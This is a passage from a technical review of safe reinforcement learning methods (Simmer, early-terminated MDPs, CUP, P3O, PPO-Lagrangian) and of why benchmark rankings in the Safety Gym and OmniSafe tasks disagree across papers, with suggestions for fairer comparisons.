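Simmer is designed to reduce violations during training by starting Sauté with a strict budget and raising it in stages to the real one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (also titled *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*) because they had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost.

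With a real limit of 3 in the ten-step task, Simmer might begin with a budget of 1. An agent that acts at random exceeds a budget of 1 with its second risky action, around step 4, and a budget of 3 with its fourth, around step 8. The smaller budget therefore gives the agent more penalised steps to learn from. It also provides a buffer, because the agent can exceed it by one or two units and still be within the real limit. The first batch is no safer, though, since the untrained agent acts the same way whatever its budget is.

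A fixed schedule can't respond if the agent is struggling, so Simmer has a controller that adjusts the budget $d_k$ after each round of training:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \mathrm{clip}\Big(K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i,\ -\delta,\ \delta\Big), \qquad e_k = d_k^{\mathrm{ref}} - \hat{C}_k.$$

Here $d_k^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the scheduled budget and $\hat{C}_k$ is the measured cost. For an almost-sure constraint, $\hat{C}_k$ is the cost of the worst episode in the batch. The clip keeps each change within $\delta$. This is a PID controller without the derivative term, and it adjusts the budget, whereas Stooke and colleagues' controller adjusts the multiplier.

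In the pendulum tests the gains were $K_P = 0.01$ and $K_I = 0.005$. If the scheduled cost is 15 and the worst episode's cost is 25, the error is −10 and the basic rule lowers the budget by only 0.15. If the same error persists for ten rounds, the sum of errors grows and the budget falls by 3.75 in total. The budget therefore becomes noticeably stricter only when a problem lasts beyond one bad batch. The full version also smooths the error and stops the sum from growing while the clip limits changes to the budget.

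A second version, Q-Simmer, learns when to move between a fixed set of budgets. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible move from experience. When the agent is well over its budget, lowering the budget earns a reward of 2 and any other choice earns −1. When the agent is well under it, raising the budget earns 2. Q-Simmer still needs the list of budgets, but not a timetable for changing them.

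On the pendulum, both versions had far fewer episodes over the limit than Sauté with PPO, apart from a burst at the beginning. The controller did better than Q-Simmer, though it had more prior information. Sootla and colleagues call the initial burst inevitable for their approach. They found that a lower starting budget makes it smaller but does not remove it, and they see no way to avoid it without assuming more about the environment.

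The Simmer paper gives exact figures for six Safety Gym tasks, where the researchers combined Simmer with PID-Lagrangian and a constraint on average cost. The budget rose by 5 every 200 rounds, from 10 to 25. The training costs below are cost rates multiplied by an episode length of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Final return: Simmer | Final return: PID-Lagrangian | Training cost per episode: Simmer | Training cost per episode: PID-Lagrangian |
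|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| Point Button | 10.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| Point Push | 10.3 | 10.5 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
| Car Goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| Car Button | 1.9 | 1.1 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| Car Push | 8.0 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Simmer reduced the cost incurred during training by 22% to 30%, with about the same final return in most tasks. But its schedule of cost limits alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is almost exactly the cost per episode of Simmer's agents in five of the six tasks. PID-Lagrangian had a limit of 25 throughout, and its agents mostly incurred costs of about 25. Each agent incurred roughly the cost its limits allowed, so lower limits led to lower costs. This is a benefit if the costs represent real harm, but it isn't evidence that Simmer's agents made fewer mistakes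 relative to their limits.

Simmer also needs more data, as the researchers acknowledge, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget. Each stage of 200 rounds takes about 10.6 million steps, more than a complete training run in OmniSafe's benchmark.

The Simmer agents in these tests also had the safety state as an input, but PID-Lagrangian did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. The safety state may have mattered on its own. On the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging with its default settings, but with the safety state added it had almost no violations of its average limit. The paper gives the example of a robot with two routes through a hazard zone. Both routes are within the limit, but they cross, and a robot that can't see its remaining budget may switch routes at the crossing and exceed the limit.

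### Ending the episode at the limit

A more direct way to limit the harm is to stop the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its cost limit. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turn this common trick into a general method in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. The environment keeps a running total of the cost. The agent receives its normal reward while the total is within the limit, and once the total goes over, the episode ends with a final reward $r_e$. They prove that in environments without randomness, the best policy for this modified problem is also the best for the original constrained one if $r_e$ is low enough.

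In the ten-step task, a fourth risky action would end the episode. With $r_e = 0$, this is enough to deter the agent, because each safe step it loses would have earned 0.4. If the rewards were negative, $r_e$ would have to be negative too, for the same reason that Sauté's penalty would. Unlike Sauté, this method also stops an agent that has exceeded its safety budget from doing more harm in that episode.

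The drawback is that the agent sees less of its environment. Sun and colleagues show this with a maze bordered by lava, where an agent that moves at random and stops when it first touches the lava rarely gets far from its starting point. To address this, they add a context model, which summarises the agent's recent experience and is meant to help it act well in unfamiliar places. Their experiments also use a stricter rule than the theory requires, ending the episode at the first cost even in tasks that allow some cost.

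OmniSafe includes a version that stops each episode at the normal cost limit of 25. With PPO, this version earned more reward than PPO-Sauté in all eight navigation tasks. The last column is an estimate of what unconstrained PPO would have earned if its episodes had stopped at a cost of 25, assuming reward and cost build up evenly over an episode.

| Task | PPO-Sauté: reward / cost | Early termination: reward / cost | PPO stopped at 25: estimated reward |
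|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 7.1 / 20.0 | 16.0 / 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Point Goal 2 | 0.8 / 14.1 | 6.1 / 25.0 | 4.0 |
| Point Button 1 | −1.5 / 22.6 | 7.5 / 24.3 | 4.4 |
| Point Button 2 | −1.4 / 12.0 | 6.9 / 25.0 | 3.9 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7.1 / 21.7 | 17.9 / 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Car Goal 2 | 0.9 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 25.0 | 3.8 |
| Car Button 1 | −1.7 / 51.9 | 4.5 / 25.0 | 1.2 |
| Car Button 2 | −1.9 / 47.3 | 4.9 / 25.0 | 1.7 |

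An agent that ignores safety would also have beaten PPO-Sauté in every task if its episodes had ended at a cost of 25, so outscoring Sauté is weak evidence that early termination teaches caution. The early-terminated agents' lead over the last column is better evidence, because it suggests that they learned to earn more reward per unit of cost. That lead is uncertain in some tasks. On Point Button 1, for example, the reward of 7.5 has a spread of 8.5.

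The cut-off guarantees that no training episode accumulates a cost much above 25, even in the first batch. None of the other methods can guarantee this. But the cut-off doesn't limit the harm per step. Unconstrained PPO on Car Button 1 has a cost of 374 per 1,000 steps, so an agent that behaved the same way would reach 25 after about 67 steps, then start a new episode and do the same again. Ten million steps of training would contain about 150,000 short episodes instead of 10,000 long ones, with the same total cost. On a physical robot, someone would also have to reset the machine after each episode, and stopping would have to be safe, which it is for a slow cart but not for a drone in flight.

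The environment imposes the cap, and the policy may not have learned to respect the limit at all. In five of the eight tasks, the final cost was exactly 25.00 with zero spread, so the cut-off was evidently still ending episodes after ten million training steps. Without the cut-off, those agents would probably exceed the limit when deployed.

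## Why do published rankings of these methods disagree?

CUP and P3O each beat PPO-Lagrangian in the papers that introduced them, but neither does so consistently when all three methods are run on the same codebase. Across OmniSafe's fourteen tasks, P3O earns more reward than PPO-Lagrangian only in Hopper. CUP earns more in six tasks, but its average cost exceeds the limit in four of those six.

The two sets of results agree in some environments, such as Hopper, where CUP's return was about twice PPO-Lagrangian's in the CUP paper and 1.8 times as high in OmniSafe's tests. The largest reversal is in Humanoid, where CUP's return was more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's in the CUP paper but 8% lower in OmniSafe's tests.

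### Different tasks, limits and training lengths

P3O's results don't strictly conflict with OmniSafe's, because P3O's main comparison used AntCircle and PointGather, and neither is among OmniSafe's fourteen tasks. P3O could do well on those two tasks and poorly on OmniSafe's. CUP's speed-limit tasks share names with OmniSafe's, but CUP limited the robot's speed summed over an episode, while OmniSafe apparently limits the number of steps above a speed threshold.

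A different cost limit can change which method looks best, as Sauer found in his master's thesis. He tested OmniSafe's versions of CPO, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian alongside SEditor, in which a second policy corrects the first one's actions. He ended every episode at the first unsafe step, so the average cost was the probability of a violation in an episode. With a limit of 0.394 on Point Goal 1, SEditor earned the most reward and stayed close to the limit. With a limit of 0.1, only CPO complied, though it earned less reward than before. At 0.01, neither SEditor nor CPO could do the task. PPO-Lagrangian behaved the same at every limit, committing a violation in about half of its episodes. Sauer did not retune the methods for the lower limits, which may have hurt some more than others.

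Training length may explain the reversal in Humanoid. Plain PPO's return there was 1,106 in OmniSafe's million-step test and 9,116 after ten million steps. CUP's return in its own paper was 1,067, which suggests a short run. If so, CUP may have learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian, which then caught up in OmniSafe's longer runs. This is a guess, since a different version of the simulated robot could also explain the low scores.

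### One setting for all, or a setting for each

Researchers have more reason to tune the method they are introducing than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced P3O, attributed PPO-Lagrangian's weak results in their paper partly to its multiplier settings. OmniSafe's developers used the same settings across all environments, which treats the methods equally but puts those that need different settings for different tasks at a disadvantage.

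Two student projects show how much tuning can matter, although neither tested CUP, P3O or the original Sauté. In *Safety First*, an undergraduate study at Carleton College, Bradie, Haas and colleagues used OmniSafe to train a car on Car Goal 2 and a humanoid on the velocity task. They compared PPO and TRPO with versions that added a Lagrange multiplier, Simmer or both, and changed one setting at a time.

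The number of steps between policy updates mattered most. On the car task with a cost limit of 100, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both scored less than 5 when they updated every 1,024 steps. Updating every 20,000 steps raised PPO-Lagrangian's score to about 10 and TRPO-Lagrangian's to between 10 and 25, which opened a gap between two methods that had looked similar.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that updates every 1,024 steps estimates its policy's cost from about one episode. A multiplier adjusted on the basis of single episodes mostly responds to chance. In the ten-step task at $p = 0.3$, the standard deviation of the cost is 1.45 for one episode and 0.32 for the average of 20.

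The multiplier's learning rate also affected the results. Bradie and colleagues lowered it from OmniSafe's default of 0.035 to 0.0035 and 0.00035, again with a cost limit of 100. Both lower rates gave higher returns, and the agent still met the limit by the end. A slow multiplier lets the agent learn the task before the constraint has much effect, but the agent also incurs more cost early on. A lower rate can therefore improve a method's rank when studies compare final policies but worsen it when they compare safety during training. Most of the study's initial runs used a single seed, so its smaller differences are unreliable, though the researchers repeated the learning-rate test with several seeds.

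Sauer tuned each method separately for each task with an automated search for good settings. Each search ran for about 96 hours on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and tried every candidate on three seeds for up to 2.5 million steps. He then trained the best candidate for ten million steps on five new seeds. In a simpler task with one obstacle, small changes in the settings could turn an agent that always reached the goal into one that always crashed.

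PPO-Lagrangian still performed poorly after tuning. On Point Goal 2, it had 16,326 violations during training, compared with 4,357 for CPO and 4,720 for plain PPO, which ignores cost. On Car Goal 1, CPO had about half as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian, but in OmniSafe's table the order is reversed, with PPO-Lagrangian under the cost limit and CPO well over it.

Sauer changed the tasks as well as the tuning, so his results don't show that better tuning would reverse OmniSafe's ranking in general. Besides ending episodes early, he removed some obstacles and gave the robot a sharper distance sensor. The search was also harder for PPO-Lagrangian, which had five settings to tune in the same number of hours as CPO's three. Choosing settings after 2.5 million steps favours those that work early, which may not be best for a run four times as long.

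### Seeds, and a mean of 107

The experiments also used different numbers of seeds. The P3O paper used five, as does OmniSafe's benchmark script. The CUP paper gives ten for its MuJoCo results but both three and ten for Safety Gym. More runs make an average more reliable, but its standard error (the typical size of its random error) shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so going from three runs to ten cuts it by a little less than half.

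Five runs per method are too few to rank methods with close scores. On Point Goal 1, CUP earned 14.4 and PPO-Lagrangian 13.0 in OmniSafe's table, each with a spread of about 7. If the spread reflects differences between training runs, each method would need about 175 runs before a gap of this size reached two standard errors, so chance could easily decide which comes first. Chance is a much poorer explanation for P3O's score of 1.6 on the same task, which is more than three standard errors below PPO-Lagrangian's even with five runs each.

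Average costs are harder to interpret than average rewards because a few very high values can dominate the mean. CUP's mean cost on Point Goal 2 was 107.3 ± 204.26, against a limit of 25. Costs can't be negative, so a spread nearly twice the mean implies that most results were well below the mean and a few were far above it.

Even the mean and spread together don't show how often the agent met the limit. Both of the following sets of ten evaluations would produce CUP's figures:

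| | Typical evaluations | Bad evaluations | Within the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Eight with a cost of 5 | Two with a cost of 516 | 8 of 10 |
| Constant failure | Nine with a cost of 39 | One with a cost of 720 | 0 of 10 |

In the first case, CUP is cautious but sometimes fails badly, and in the second it never meets the limit. Someone choosing a method for a real robot would want to know which case applies.

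Rare failures can also lead small studies of the same code to opposite conclusions about its safety. Suppose that each training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a policy with a cost of 516, and otherwise produces one with a cost of 5. A study with three seeds has a 51% chance of having no bad runs, in which case it would report that the method is comfortably within the limit. That chance falls to 33% with five seeds and 11% with ten.

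The choice of average can have the same effect. For the set with rare failures, the interquartile mean that Belouadah and colleagues used would give a cost of 5 instead of 107. This average is a sensible way to stop a lucky run from inflating the reward, but for cost it discards the failures that matter most.

### When and how researchers measure cost

Some researchers average cost over training, and others measure it at the end. This difference probably explains little of the conflict over CUP, because the CUP paper averages over the last 500 rounds and OmniSafe's scores also come from the end of training. It matters more for PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost can oscillate, as it did in the ten-step task. Bradie and colleagues saw this on the humanoid task, where cost and return both fell after cost exceeded 25 and rose again once cost was below 25. An average over many rounds hides such swings,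 while the result of a single test at the end depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

How researchers run the final test can also affect the ranking. During training, a policy usually picks its actions with some randomness, but in a test it may always take its most likely action. Sauer retested the best run of each method without the randomness. On Point Goal 1, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian had been about equally unsafe during training, and CPO had been the safest. In the retest, PPO was clearly the worst of the four, and SEditor was slightly safer than CPO. Sauer also switched from an average over five runs to a single run, so we can't tell which change altered the order.

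Discounting changes what a cost limit means. Yang and colleagues define CUP's limit on discounted cost, and Ji and colleagues do the same in the Safety-Gymnasium paper. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted total of 25 but an undiscounted total of 250 over 1,000 steps. An agent could therefore meet a limit of 25 on discounted cost while its undiscounted cost is ten times that limit. If each step costs at most 1, a total discounted at 0.99 can never exceed 100, so OmniSafe's costs of up to 960 must be undiscounted totals, even if the formulas define cost as discounted.

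CUP's limit of 103 in the Ant task allows a steady speed of about 1.03 if costs are discounted, but only 0.1 if they are summed over 1,000 steps. This is good evidence that scores from different papers aren't comparable, but weaker evidence that their rankings aren't. A stricter limit is harder for every method to meet, and it changes the ranking only if some methods perform better under it than others, as CPO did in Sauer's tests.

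### The same algorithm in different code

Implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently. For example, P3O's penalty factor is fixed in some versions and rises during training in others.

The clearest evidence on why rankings disagree comes from algorithms with no safety features. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared its library's PPO and TRPO with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the velocity tasks, recording only the reward.

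| Task | PPO: OmniSafe | PPO: Tianshou | PPO: Stable-Baselines3 | TRPO: OmniSafe | TRPO: Tianshou | TRPO: Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 | 105 | 37 | 259 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 | 3,313 | 4,256 | 7,185 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 | 2,698 | 1,347 | 2,467 |

On Swimmer, PPO scored 2.4 times as high in Stable-Baselines3 as in OmniSafe, and the gap of 161 is much larger than either spread (88 and 20). More training wouldn't have closed the gap, because OmniSafe's PPO still scored only 120 after ten million steps. The gap on HalfCheetah (3,507 against 5,075) is less certain because Stable-Baselines3's score has a spread of 2,225. On Hopper, however, OmniSafe's PPO scored more than three times as high as Stable-Baselines3's.

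The choice of library also changes the ranking. On Hopper, PPO and TRPO perform equally well in OmniSafe, PPO scores higher in Tianshou (though the difference is within the spread), and TRPO's return is nearly three times PPO's in Stable-Baselines3. If a safety method built on TRPO beat one built on PPO in a library like Stable-Baselines3, the safety component might not have contributed to the result.

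These gaps reflect differences in settings as well as code. Stable-Baselines3 used settings chosen for each environment, while OmniSafe used one set for all of them. Together, code and settings can change a score by a factor of two or three, which is as large as most of the gains in the CUP and P3O papers. Measuring the effect of the code alone would require running both libraries with identical settings.

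Scores from a single library can also change. PPO-Sauté's reward on Car Goal 1 is −0.65 in the OmniSafe paper by Ji and colleagues, but 7.12 in OmniSafe's online table. TRPO-Sauté's reward on the same task is 1.89 in the paper and 16.67 online. Each method's scores on the six velocity tasks are the same in the paper and online, so the developers apparently replaced only some of the runs. Depending on which source someone cites, Sauté's result on Car Goal 1 is either a complete failure or a modest success.

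### Overlapping authors

These papers share several authors. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang co-wrote the CUP, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe papers. The last two papers have ten authors each, nine of whom are the same. Long Yang is the first author of the CUP paper and Linrui Zhang of the P3O paper, and each co-wrote the other's paper. None of P3O's authors worked on OmniSafe or Safety-Gymnasium.

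The overlap makes CUP's unfavourable results more credible. Ji contributed equally with Long Yang to the CUP paper and was also a core developer of OmniSafe, so the shared code is unlikely to misrepresent CUP through ignorance of how it works. He and his co-authors also had no obvious reason to make their own method look bad. People other than P3O's developers wrote the shared version of P3O, so its poor scores may reflect a weakness in the method, but they could also come from a mistake or an unsuitable setting in that version.

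The OmniSafe paper reports that its developers tested their algorithms to confirm that the results were consistent with the original papers. This gives some reassurance about P3O, but an implementation can roughly match a published score on one task and still produce a different ranking on fourteen others.

Later studies often reuse the same code. Sauer, Bradie and colleagues, and Belouadah and colleagues all ran OmniSafe's versions of the older methods, so an error in one of those versions would affect every study that used it. Agreement among these studies shows that a result can be repeated with OmniSafe, but it is weaker evidence than an independent replication from the method's published description.

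### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would tune every method, including the Lagrangian baseline, with the same number of training runs, because a fixed number of hours gives faster programs more attempts. It would report both the default and the tuned scores. The researchers would choose the settings on one group of seeds and test them on another, as Sauer did. They would also run each method at several cost limits, since the best method at a loose limit may fail at a strict one.

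To separate the effect of the safety method from that of the underlying algorithm, researchers would compare versions built on the same base, such as PPO, with the same number of steps between updates. They would also get at least one result from a second, independently written implementation with matching settings.

A fuller report would give the final reward, the undiscounted cost per episode, the share of episodes over the cost limit and the total cost during training for each run. It would also state whether the policy sampled its actions randomly in the final test. Averages are useful for a summary table, but the individual results should be available too. For CUP on Point Goal 2, a list of ten costs would be enough to show whether most evaluations met the limit or none did.
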